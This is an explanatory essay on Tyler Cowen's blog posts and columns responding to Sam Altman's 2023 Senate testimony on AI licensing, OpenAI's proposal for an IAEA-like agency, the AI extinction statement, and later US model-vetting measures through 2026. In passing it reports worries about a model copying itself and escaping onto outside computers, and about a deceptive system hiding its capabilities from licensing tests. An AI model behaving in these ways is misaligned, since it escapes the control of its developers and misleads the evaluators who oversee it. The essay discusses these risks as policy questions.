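# Marginal Revolution on Sam Altman's Senate testimony and the AI extinction statement of May 2023

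## The Senate hearing, the extinction statement and the two bloggers

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement, which Altman signed, warning that AI could cause human extinction. The economist Tyler Cowen, writing on a blog and in a newspaper column, supported neither the licensing proposal nor the statement, because he thought licensing was premature and expected the warning to backfire.

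Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, who both teach economics at George Mason University in Virginia, have written the blog Marginal Revolution since 2003. They publish several posts a day, mostly abstracts of new papers with a line of comment, lists of links and notes on books, and occasionally a longer argument. Tabarrok often writes about regulators and the harm their caution does. In May 2023 he wrote about the Food and Drug Administration's doubts about an over-the-counter birth control pill, and about a book on the failures of the American response to Covid. Cowen covers a wider range of subjects and also writes for Bloomberg Opinion, the commentary section of the financial news company. He often posts excerpts from his new columns on the blog with a sentence or two of his own, as he did on Marginal Revolution (2023) that month with a column about banking. His blog posts tend to be brief and allusive.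 The columns have to make sense to readers of local papers, so they explain more of his reasoning.

### The hearing of May 16

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law called three witnesses: Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a long-standing critic of the methods behind current AI. Tech Policy Press published Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the session the same day. The chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written for him. Senators spent much of the rest of the hearing expressing regret about social media, which several thought Congress had left alone for too long. Dick Durbin of Illinois could not recall large companies ever coming before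 the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government combine licensing and testing for any model above a threshold of capability. Under licensing, a developer would need a government permit to build or release such a model, and the government could withdraw the permit. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, noted that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham asked about an agency more nimble than Congress, and Altman said the company would be enthusiastic. Graham then said the agency should be able to put a company out of business by taking away its licence. Altman answered, "Clearly that should be part of what an agency can do."

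Montgomery disagreed. IBM wanted what she called precision regulation, with rules for particular uses of AI that would be strictest where the risk to people is greatest, and with existing agencies doing most of the regulating. When Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a licence, and she later told Cory Booker of New Jersey that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency. Her position was still the closest at the hearing to the one Cowen took that autumn, when he proposed leaving each use of AI to the body that already regulates the field.

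The fullest version of Altman's plan came in reply to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman gave three:

- A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", could revoke the licence, and would make sure that developers complied with safety standards.
- The standards would consist of specific tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model must pass before anyone deploys it. Altman's example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
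- Independent experts, employed neither by the company nor by the agency, would audit the model against the stated thresholds.

Marcus's list overlapped with this. He wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for drugs, a monitoring agency with the power to recall products, and money for safety research. Kennedy then asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer such rules. "I love my current job," Altman said, adding that OpenAI would be happy to recommend people who could. He also told Kennedy that he held no equity in the company.

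None of this settled where the threshold would lie, and the burden of the scheme depends almost entirely on that. When Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked about it, Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the figure would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, which is harder but more accurate. He suggested the ability to change a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. The first is very broad. A persuasive chatbot might meet it, so much of the industry could need a licence or not, depending on how an agency wrote the test.

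Altman limited the licensing proposal to future systems. When Mazie Hirono of Hawaii observed that a rule requiring labels on generated images hardly needed a licensing scheme, he agreed. He told her that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work. He was not sure how long it would take to get there. Readers of the coverage could easily miss this distinction. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) ran under a headline saying that an agency was "needed ASAP".

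He also narrowed it by size. When Peter Welch of Vermont asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman said it could slow American industry so much that China or another country moved ahead, or impose a burden that a company like OpenAI could carry but a smaller one could not. He said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and leave room for start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers.

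Marcus, who wanted an agency, added regulatory capture to that list of perils, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. He described rules that achieve little except to keep out "the little players". Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, went further. He doubted that an agency would work, and said that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they are supposed to watch. He proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies in federal court.

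Blumenthal's own exchanges with Altman were friendlier. In one, the senator quoted an old line of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied that he expected some jobs to disappear and better ones to replace them. Marcus pointed out that employment was surely not Altman's worst fear and that the committee had yet to hear what was. Altman then said, without mentioning extinction, that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong it could go quite wrong.

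Later Blumenthal warned that Congress could create ten new agencies to no effect if it did not give them money and scientific expertise. Without those, he told the witnesses, "you guys will run circles around 'em". He had spent most of his career in law enforcement, including twenty years as attorney general of Connecticut, and said he could think of five failures for every success in government regulation. The International Atomic Energy Agency was among the bodies he named. Altman still impressed him. "Sam Altman is night and day compared to other CEOs," he told reporters, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, which judged the licensing proposal not yet ready for use.

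### OpenAI's proposal of May 22

Earlier in the hearing, Durbin had asked how an American regulator could deal with AI from abroad, and Altman had cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent. He conceded that the idea sounded naive. But the most advanced models depend on scarce chips and a supply chain over which the United States has much power, and he thought Washington could use that power to set standards that other countries would have to work with.

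Six days later Altman and two of OpenAI's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, expanded on this in a short text called "Governance of Superintelligence". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly survey of AI news, reprinted all of it in *AI #13*. The three founders thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate their work on such systems, perhaps by joining a project set up by governments or by agreeing to limit how fast frontier capabilities could grow each year. They also called for more technical research, since nobody yet knew how to make a superintelligence safe.

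OpenAI's suggestion of "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts" drew Cowen's attention. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency OpenAI proposed would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a model, and set how securely they had to guard it. Tracking computing power and electricity would help it find these projects, much as the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium. Companies could begin by adopting some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into law. The founders wanted the agency to concentrate on threats to humanity's survival and let each country decide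 matters such as what an AI may say.

They wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below the threshold without licences or audits, because the risks of existing systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. This matches what Altman had told Hirono and Welch, and it makes the proposal narrower than a general call to regulate AI.

The founders also explained why they were building something they considered so dangerous. They expected it to make the world much better, and they thought that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. Mowshowitz liked the document on the whole but noticed that the founders never said they expected to get through the risks safely, or why. A more important omission, for an agency modelled on the IAEA, is what would happen to a country that refused to join, or that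 joined and then cheated. Cowen replied a few days later. He mentioned North Korea, which left the IAEA when it wanted nuclear weapons, but wrote more about how little the agency had mattered to the arms race and how much had depended on the United States.

### The statement of May 30

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

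Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, explained the statement's purpose in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He wanted AI researchers to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed. He said that few people had thought about pandemics before Covid, and that it was not too early to set up institutions to keep AI from catching the world off guard in the same way. He did not dismiss present harms such as misinformation and malicious use, but he wanted governments and the industry to confront the larger danger too, with as much effort as had gone into avoiding nuclear war.

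The sentence made news because of who signed it, and the center had checked the signatures by email or personal contact. The heads of three leading AI companies signed, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the world's two most cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in their field. Other signatories included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Sutskever and David Silver, scientists behind the GPT models and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Signatories from outside computing included professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, along with philosophers, legal scholars and a former president of Estonia. Some of the AI professors came from Chinese universities.

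The center noted that no leaders from Meta, the owner of Facebook, had signed. An AFP story in Energy Daily reported that Marcus had not signed either, although he had sat beside Altman two weeks before and talked about threats to democracy. In March he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Altman had taken the opposite side on that letter, telling Hawley at the hearing that what mattered was audits and safety standards, "not a calendar clock pause". The May statement contained no call for a pause or any other policy, which presumably made it easier for the heads of competing laboratories to sign. The lack of policy was also one of Cowen's objections to the statement.

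One signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, soon had second thoughts. He wrote on June 1, in Schneier on Security's *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), that he should learn not to sign group statements, though he still thought catastrophic risk from AI was worth worrying about. Mowshowitz was delighted, and reported in *AI #14: A Very Good Sentence* that CNN and *The New York Times* had put the word "extinction" at the centre of their coverage, and that when the question came up at the White House this time "no one laughed".

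### Cowen's texts in order

Cowen had already declared his general sympathies before any of this. About a week before the hearing, Marginal Revolution carried an excerpt from a Bloomberg column of his on who counts as an expert on AI risk. In the days after the statement the blog had posts on Marginal Revolution about Chinese and Emirati competition in AI and about a false story of an AI simulation, but Cowen made his case against the statement in his column. No text by Tabarrok on either the hearing or the statement has come to light. Cowen's responses to the events of May are these:

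- May 23–25, 2023: *How effective was the IAEA?*, a blog post on OpenAI's proposal, doubtful that an international agency would achieve much without American power behind it.
- Week of May 30, 2023, reprinted on June 3: *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, the Bloomberg column on the statement.
- Week of October 30, 2023: *New laws to regulate AI would be premature*, a Bloomberg column against licensing AI for the time being, which sets out what Cowen had told a closed Senate forum the week before.

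## Licensing, regulatory capture and an international agency

Cowen objected to both an international agency and a domestic licence, for reasons that had little to do with competition. Many people who heard Altman ask for licences concluded that OpenAI wanted protection from competitors, and economists published similar accusations within a day of the hearing.

### How a licence can protect incumbents

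Economists say a firm is "raising rivals' costs" when it supports a burden on its whole industry because the burden weighs more on its competitors. Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the theory in 1983. The economist Lynne Kiesling applied it to Altman in *ShackledAI*, a post published on Knowledge Problem on the day of the hearing. She quoted a passage in which Salop and Scheffman compare the strategy with predatory pricing, where a large firm sells at a loss until a smaller one gives up. Raising a rival's costs is cheaper because the large firm doesn't have to give up profits now for uncertain profits later. The large firm can gain even if the rival survives, since a rival with higher costs produces less and lets the large firm raise its price or its market share. A mandatory product standard, they wrote, may exclude rivals and cost the large firm almost nothing.

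As a hypothetical example, suppose a licence costs $10 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers, whatever the size of the developer. A company with 100 million users pays 10 cents per user, and a company with 1 million users pays $10. If both would otherwise earn $12 a year per user, the large company now earns $11.90 and the small one $2. The small company will probably have to charge more. If that lets the large company raise its own price by $1 without losing customers, it takes in an extra $100 million, compared with the $10 million it paid for the licence. The large company would gain no advantage if the licence instead cost 10 cents per user, because its advantage depends on the cost being fixed.

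The fixed cost of getting a license can keep small firms out from the first day, even if no company has influenced the agency. Regulatory capture is a separate danger that tends to grow over the years as an agency comes to rely on the firms it oversees.

The day after the hearing, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, added that a start-up seeking money would have to tell investors that the government might delay or reject its product, perhaps under criteria that incumbents had proposed. Some people at Google feared that open-source models left the large companies without a "moat" against competitors, and Gans thought a licence would be a good way to dig one and "fill a moat with crocodiles". Antitrust law could not remove the barrier, because the government would have created it.

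Gans also worried about start-ups that succeed. Such a firm could apply for a licence or sell itself to a company that already had one, and the difficulty of getting a licence would lower its sale price. He saw the same pattern in biotechnology, where small firms need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to reach the market and pharmaceutical companies have more bargaining power. He preferred to have developers register their models and pay for any harm that occurred.

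*AI's Future*, a 2023 Law & Liberty essay against a licensing agency, argues that officials get blamed for licensing a product that causes trouble, while hardly anyone notices when they keep a useful one off the market. The agency would also have to choose between a detailed code, which would soon be out of date, and a vague standard, which would give officials so much discretion that companies would lobby them to hold back competitors.

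Altman had tried to meet the objection about small firms by exempting them, but he wanted to define the exemption by computing power or capability, not by number of customers. In the example, the company with 1 million users would pay nothing if its model fell below the line, while the large company would still pay for its own licence. If the smaller company's model were as capable as OpenAI's, however, it would pay the full $10 per user. The exemption therefore helps firms that build smaller models, but not the few that might displace OpenAI.

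Those few, however, have already spent a great deal. If training such a model costs $500 million (another invented figure), a $10 million licence adds 2 percent, which would rarely decide whether anyone enters the market. Delay and the chance of refusal would matter more, and Altman did not say how long a licence would take or on what grounds the agency could withhold one. The licensing threshold could also reach smaller firms, because as algorithms improve, a capability that only three companies can build this year may be within reach of dozens a few years later. So the economists had a strong case against a broad licence, but a much weaker one against what Altman said he wanted, a licence for only the handful of largest models.

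### Whether Altman's motives matter

Kiesling conceded that OpenAI might sincerely believe in regulation and that its nonprofit status might matter. But she wrote that an organisation that does not maximise profit may still want market share, which would give it a reason to recommend tests it already performs.

Two economists sceptical of regulation did not want to argue about Altman's sincerity. Eli Dourado doubted that Altman's motives were selfish but thought he was "wrong on the merits", and wanted to debate those. Robin Hanson, Cowen's colleague at George Mason, wrote that people's attitude to dominant firms seeking regulation should not depend much on "our personal readings of CEO sincerity".

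Mowshowitz, in *AI #12*, quoted both and agreed with Hanson about how an ideal discussion would go. But critics were already citing Altman's supposed bad faith as evidence that the rules must be good for OpenAI and therefore bad for everyone else, so Mowshowitz thought the evidence against bad faith mattered too. He pointed out that Altman had no salary and no equity. He did not blame anyone for presuming that a chief executive tells Congress whatever suits the company, but he did not think Altman was mainly doing that, since Altman would share everyone else's fate if AI went wrong. He also passed on a joke that cigarette and fossil fuel companies had played down the risks of their products because they were nobly "declining the chance to build a regulatory moat".

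Mowshowitz differed from the economists mainly about the danger. He wrote that he too would oppose regulation if he saw no risk of AI killing everyone or taking control of the future. He agreed with Hawley's remark at the hearing that industries always capture their agencies, but added that "in this case I'm fine with it". Presumably he would accept a market of three or four licensed companies in exchange for some control over what they build. Kiesling had no reason to accept that trade, since she thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks and feared a moral panic.

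### Cowen on the IAEA

Cowen's post on OpenAI's plan for an international agency, "How effective was the IAEA?", consists largely of quotations from a 564-page official work on the IAEA. He wrote that he was "not in general opposed to this approach". But he thought it needed "very strong bilateral supplements" from the United States, and that these would require the US to dominate AI as it had once dominated nuclear weapons.

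The passages he chose describe how the United States, the agency's most powerful member, bypassed the IAEA in the late 1950s and early 1960s by arranging to supply nuclear material directly to other countries. One reason was that the agency had failed to develop effective safeguards, the inspections and accounts that show where the material goes. Another was that direct deals let the United States choose its partners, whereas an international body would have had to respond to any member state, whatever its politics or alliances. The most serious setback came in 1958, when the United States accepted the safeguards of EURATOM, the European nuclear community, as a substitute for those of the IAEA.

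Cowen then listed the IAEA's failures. The agency took years to set up. Iraq ran a nuclear weapons programme for several years, perhaps a decade, before the agency detected it. North Korea broke its agreement and left. For nearly forty years, according to the official work, the agency "remained essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race".

That last quotation is weaker evidence than it looks, because no treaty ever gave the agency power over the American and Soviet arsenals. Iraq is a better example, because finding a secret programme was the inspectors' job, although the agency responded by drawing up wider inspection rights in 1997. The Law & Liberty essay cited Cowen's post and predicted that an AI agency would do even worse, arguing that dangerous AI research is harder to verify than nuclear research. That may be true of research on a few machines, but it is less obvious for the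 enormous data centres that train frontier models. OpenAI proposed finding these by their computing power and electricity use, an idea the essay does not discuss.

Cowen noted that people often describe the nuclear sector as having partly captured the IAEA. "I do not consider that bad news," he wrote, though he called it sobering for anyone who expected much from the agency. Gans and Hawley, by contrast, see capture as the harm itself. Cowen didn't explain his milder view, but he may have held it because he feared that an international agreement would lead to "excess regulation at the domestic level", and an agency on good terms with its industry is less likely to regulate it too much. If so, his worry was nearly the opposite of that of Gans, who feared that a regulator would be too kind to OpenAI.

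He saw one likely benefit, though he phrased it as a question. The "non-crazy nations" would have a systematic framework to work within if they decided to defer to pressure from the United States.

### Cowen's case for waiting

In late October 2023 Cowen spoke at a closed Senate forum on AI research that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had convened. In a column afterwards, Cowen wrote more about speeding up AI than about restraining it. He wanted more visas for skilled foreigners, faster science funding with more freedom for programme managers to take risks, and quicker permits for semiconductor plants. He also wanted an FDA that could cope if AI doubled or tripled the number of candidate drugs.

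Cowen proposed relying on each field's existing regulators to deal with the risks, an approach known as modular regulation. Health regulators, for example, would deal with an AI that gave medical advice. He wrote that these regulators needed significant reform, which would sometimes mean more regulation and sometimes less. One hard case was an AI that diagnosed illness better than human doctors but still made mistakes. He preferred a "user beware" rule, as with looking up symptoms on Google, to malpractice law, but he thought the matter needed deeper consideration.

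He wanted to leave any more general rules until people had worked out what AI was best used for, the industry's structure had settled, the risks were better known, and it was clear whether American companies had kept their lead over China. Until then, he thought people would learn more from companies trying things in the market than officials with little expertise in AI could work out in advance.

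Cowen opposed any licence that required developers to prove that an AI would cause no harm, or was very unlikely to. He argued that the technology is too general for anyone to foresee all its uses, that users would be to blame for some of the harm, and that it would have been unwise to demand such proof for the printing press. He had made a similar point in April against the proposed six-month pause on training. In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, Cowen (2023) asked what kind of proof would allow progress to resume and warned that politicians might extend the delay indefinitely. He also expected licensing to "devolve into bureaucratic or political squabbling". The autumn column does not mention Altman's motives or shutting out competitors. No text by Tabarrok on licensing AI has come to light.

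Cowen's argument about proof does not apply to a good part of what Altman had proposed. A laboratory can test the narrow question of whether a model can copy itself onto outside computers, and it need not predict every use of the model to do so. The comparison with the printing press applies better to Marcus's idea of a general safety review like the one for drugs. In May, Understanding AI had raised a more damaging objection to Altman's tests, which was that a system skilled at deceiving people might seem less capable than it was until it was licensed.

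Modular regulation also fails to cover the dangers Altman warned about. A health regulator can deal with bad medical advice, but it has no reason to check whether a new model can escape its developer's control or break into computer networks. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) took a position between the two men. It called licensing impractical and anti-competitive but recommended technical standards and a dedicated regulator to enforce them.

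The day before Altman testified, Cowen said on the podcast EconTalk that he wanted to hear much more from the "doomsters" about exactly which part of the government was "capable of making the problem better rather than worse". He ruled out the Federal Trade Commission. He said the Commerce Department might be good in that it might not do much, but that its expertise in AI seemed highly limited and it tended to look for national champions.

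### Altman's reversal

Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, at a hearing on competitiveness led by Ted Cruz of Texas, and opposed what he had once proposed. According to a summary that Mowshowitz reprinted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Altman said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He told Brian Schatz of Hawaii that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of it going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". Peter Wildeford, who analyses AI policy, compared the two appearances and asked what had changed. Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was mainly representing his business and adapting to a different mood in Washington.

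The reversal is hard to explain under either view of Altman's motives. If he wanted a licence in 2023 to keep competitors out, he had as much reason to want one in 2025. If he sincerely thought licensing was necessary for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, those systems were two years closer. Hanson's advice looks best in hindsight, because anyone who had judged licensing by Altman's sincerity would have had to judge it again when he changed his mind, even though the arguments about fixed costs and dangerous capabilities had not changed.

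According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance suggested in Paris in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush their future competitors.

### The American measures of 2026

After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking, the Trump administration changed course and began to consider vetting new models. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons 2026) repeated the economists' argument from 2023 that mandatory approval would do little for security and would greatly harm innovation and competition.

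President Trump signed an executive order on June 2. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes its main parts as classified benchmarks, run by the National Security Agency, and a period for government review of models before release. Participation is voluntary. The White House had earlier cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Lawfare reported that some critics feared a voluntary review would turn into licensing, and that the final version shortened the period of government access from the draft's 90 days. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* gives the new length as 30 days and quotes a clause saying that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

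Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, which the government did not publish, covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling the models for all its customers. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* includes the company's statement and reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was imposing a licence requirement on the models. On June 30 the department lifted the controls. Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, to report malicious activity and to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", including those of future models. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) calls these commitments the terms of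 a surrender.

On June 26, without waiting for an order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman announced this as "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch in July. In August, Adam Conner wrote in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." By then the government had reportedly finished its voluntary framework and declined to publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October analysis for Lawfare, noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

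These events do not look much like the capture that Gans and Hawley had predicted. The first companies affected by the new system were two of the leaders, and one of them lost its best products for more than two weeks. Conner worried instead that a president might abuse the system by holding back one company's model and letting through a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which his family has invested. That worry was not far-fetched, since Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department since February. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, arbitrary and imposed after the fact. Secret rules could still come to favour incumbents, who can afford people in Washington to find out what the rules are, but there is no sign of this in the first months.

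Cowen's prediction of political squabbling proved much more accurate. When the controls came, he warned in *A Dangerous Turn in AI*, a column for The Free Press, that they might set AI back badly in America and abroad. He disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board. He reported that officials believed users had partly broken Fable 5's safeguards and said Anthropic would not fix them. The company denied both claims. The controls ended too soon to do damage on the scale he feared, though Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) suggests that such volatility was itself undercutting global governance of AI.

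His advice to wait has fared worse. Earlier in 2026, before the June order, the White House intervened informally over Mythos, and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quoted Ball and added that "this is what happens in the absence of actual regulation". Cowen's 2023 column does not consider that a government without a law on AI might use powers it held for other purposes to stop a model. The Commerce Department, which he had thought might not do much, stopped one this way. A licensing statute passed in 2023 might not have prevented the quarrel, since an administration at odds with a company could have revoked its licence. But Congress could have included published thresholds and a right to go to court, and Conner now wants it to add such limits.

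The United States also did not need an international agency to act. It cut off foreign users on its own, much as it had bypassed the IAEA in the 1950s, and restored their access after reaching terms with an American company. Cowen had expected domestic regulation to follow from an international agreement, but it arrived without one.

Cowen has not changed his mind about timing. In a post of October 22, 2026, quoted in EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026), he defended light regulation of AI for now, arguing that much of the American economy ends up with too many rules once regulation starts. He wrote that "overregulation will have decades, maybe centuries, to catch up."

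## Cowen's case against the extinction statement

Cowen's column on the statement is mostly political advice to people he disagreed with. He did not think AI was on course to pose a risk of extinction, but he said so in an aside, without arguing for it. The rest of the column explains why he thought the warning was "more likely to generate backlash than assent", whether or not the danger was real.

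Cowen was fairly generous to the people who signed the statement. He began by remarking that publicity stunts sometimes backfire, but he called the list of names impressive and mentioned "all the apparent sincerity on display". He did not accuse the companies of seeking protection from competitors.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #15*, summed up Cowen's column on the statement as "a claim it was a very bad sentence". He also quoted Cowen as calling the statement "a mistake from all points of view except perhaps that of the accelerationist" (someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible). That remark is not in the June 3 reprint, but it fits what Cowen wrote there about national security.

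### The word "extinction"

Cowen argued that the more people talk about extinction, the more likely AI is to become a matter for the national security establishment, whose priority is to defeat foreign adversaries. Its officials would push aside the staff of ordinary regulatory agencies. They would also distrust any international agreement to limit AI, because they doubt that anyone would monitor and punish China, Russia or smaller powers such as the United Arab Emirates, which had a potentially powerful system on the way. Having heard how powerful AI could become, they would insist that American AI stay ahead. The warning would speed up research that some of the signatories wanted to slow down.

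Cowen agreed with those officials that the United States needed to dominate AI. He partly welcomed the result he was warning the signatories about, though that does not make the warning wrong.

Mowshowitz could make no sense of the column's arguments and replied with questions, including whether Cowen really thought that drawing attention to extinction risk would make the risk worse. He wrote that "the questions answer themselves," but this one does not, because Cowen had described how the attention could do harm and Mowshowitz did not say which step in that account was mistaken.

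A better reply is that fear of a catastrophe can lead to an agreement as well as a race, sometimes under the same officials. American officials spent the Cold War trying to stay ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons, but they also negotiated a partial test ban in 1963 and limits on missiles in 1972.

Cowen's forecast about who would take charge has held up well. In Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024), he pointed to a plan from Schumer's Senate working group that promised a lot of federal support for AI research and treated the American lead as a matter of national security. In 2026 the National Security Agency took on testing new models, and the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic.

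It is much less clear that the word "extinction" had anything to do with this. Washington had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, more than seven months before the statement. A model's skill at hacking alarmed officials in 2026. Cowen had expected officials simply to press for speed, but the export controls held an American company back.

### Signatories who build AI

Many signatories were important AI developers, so Cowen expected ordinary people to ask them, "why don't you just stop working on AI?" He thought they had a perfectly legitimate answer, that someone less responsible might take charge if they left. But he wrote that in politics "if you are explaining, you are losing," and he doubted that the answer would prevail.

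Other critics alleged self-interest. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract everyone from data theft, heavy energy use and biased systems. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the same university, suggested that protecting against a far-fetched disaster would cost the companies less than dealing with AI's effects on labour, privacy or the environment. He added that talk of extinction made the companies' products seem very powerful, but allowed that many signatories sincerely believed in the danger.

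The accusation fits the heads of companies better than the rest of the list. Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, counted more than 250 university professors among the signatories and saw no reason for them to hype a company's products. The election forecaster Nate Silver thought it absurd to claim that warning your product could destroy civilisation was a clever marketing strategy. Someone replied that such a powerful technology might need enormous investment to "win the race", so the warning could be a decent pitch to investors.

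Cowen's version of the problem doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because the public might ask why the signatories hadn't stopped working on AI even if they were sincere. One possible answer is that Hinton, the best known of them, had stopped. He left Google at the start of May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

Another is that the makers of a dangerous technology have warned about it before. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and Columbia Journalism Review asked the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, whether AI developers were doing anything different. Mecklin did not address the comparison directly, but he thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to start managing the technology. The precedent is imperfect because the Bulletin's founders spoke up after the bomb was finished, while Altman, Hassabis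 and Amodei were still developing AI.

The companies whose leaders signed the statement went on to build far more powerful models. They would have done so whether those leaders were staying in the field to keep out someone worse or had never meant the warning, so this doesn't show whether the leaders were sincere. Cowen's point was that they have to explain themselves in either case.

### Where the signatories came from

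Cowen read the list of signatories as a chief of staff to a member of Congress might. Many of the best-known were on the West Coast, some were in Toronto, and a few were in Britain, but hardly any were in the Midwest or the South. "Where are the community bankers?" he asked. "Where are the owners of auto dealerships?" He thought someone who knew only this document might see AI safety as a left-wing project, though he did not. A politician, he argued, would take the list as a sign of a weak and narrow movement.

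Mowshowitz thought recruiting car dealers in Republican districts was a ridiculous idea. The center wanted to show what experts thought, and a car dealer's signature would not show that. On June 2 Lakshya Jain wrote that he generally heard talk of extinction only from people who had never engineered an AI system, and Alyssa Vance replied by pointing to the list of signatories. Mowshowitz saw this as a strong reason to think the statement was a good one, because people were still making the claim it was meant to refute.

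The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* emphasised that the signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Brazil. That helps counter the suspicion that only Californians worry about AI, but it would not impress Cowen's chief of staff, because people abroad who aren't American citizens can't vote for Congress. A more relevant finding in the same newsletter is a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. If so, many people in the districts Cowen had in mind already agreed with the signatories, though the signatories had not organised them. But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and a congressional aide would want to know how many of those people would change their vote over the issue.

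Later campaigners looked for a wider range of signatories. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the six-month pause letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Prince Harry, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed its call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Congress has not passed one.

### One sentence and no plan

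Cowen thought the statement might be so brief because it was a bold way to start a debate, or because the group could not agree on anything more. It came with no white paper or policy recommendations. "I praise the signers' humility, but not their political instincts," he wrote. He suspected that if scientists announced that a large asteroid was heading for Earth, they would have specific advice on how to deflect it and prepare defences. If experts say that the world might end but offer no suggestions, people may ignore them until they do.

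Hendrycks told *The New York Times* that the center had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". Columbia Journalism Review wrote that the statement was short because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Cowen's suspicion was therefore largely right. Altman wanted licences and opposed a pause, while Bengio and Russell had signed the letter asking for one.

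But a sentence can be useful without a plan. According to the preface to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the center wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took them seriously. For the concern to be common knowledge, each expert must know that the others are worried, and know that the others know it too. A researcher who has kept quiet for fear of looking foolish can then speak up. A list of policies would not have helped with this, and fewer people would have signed.

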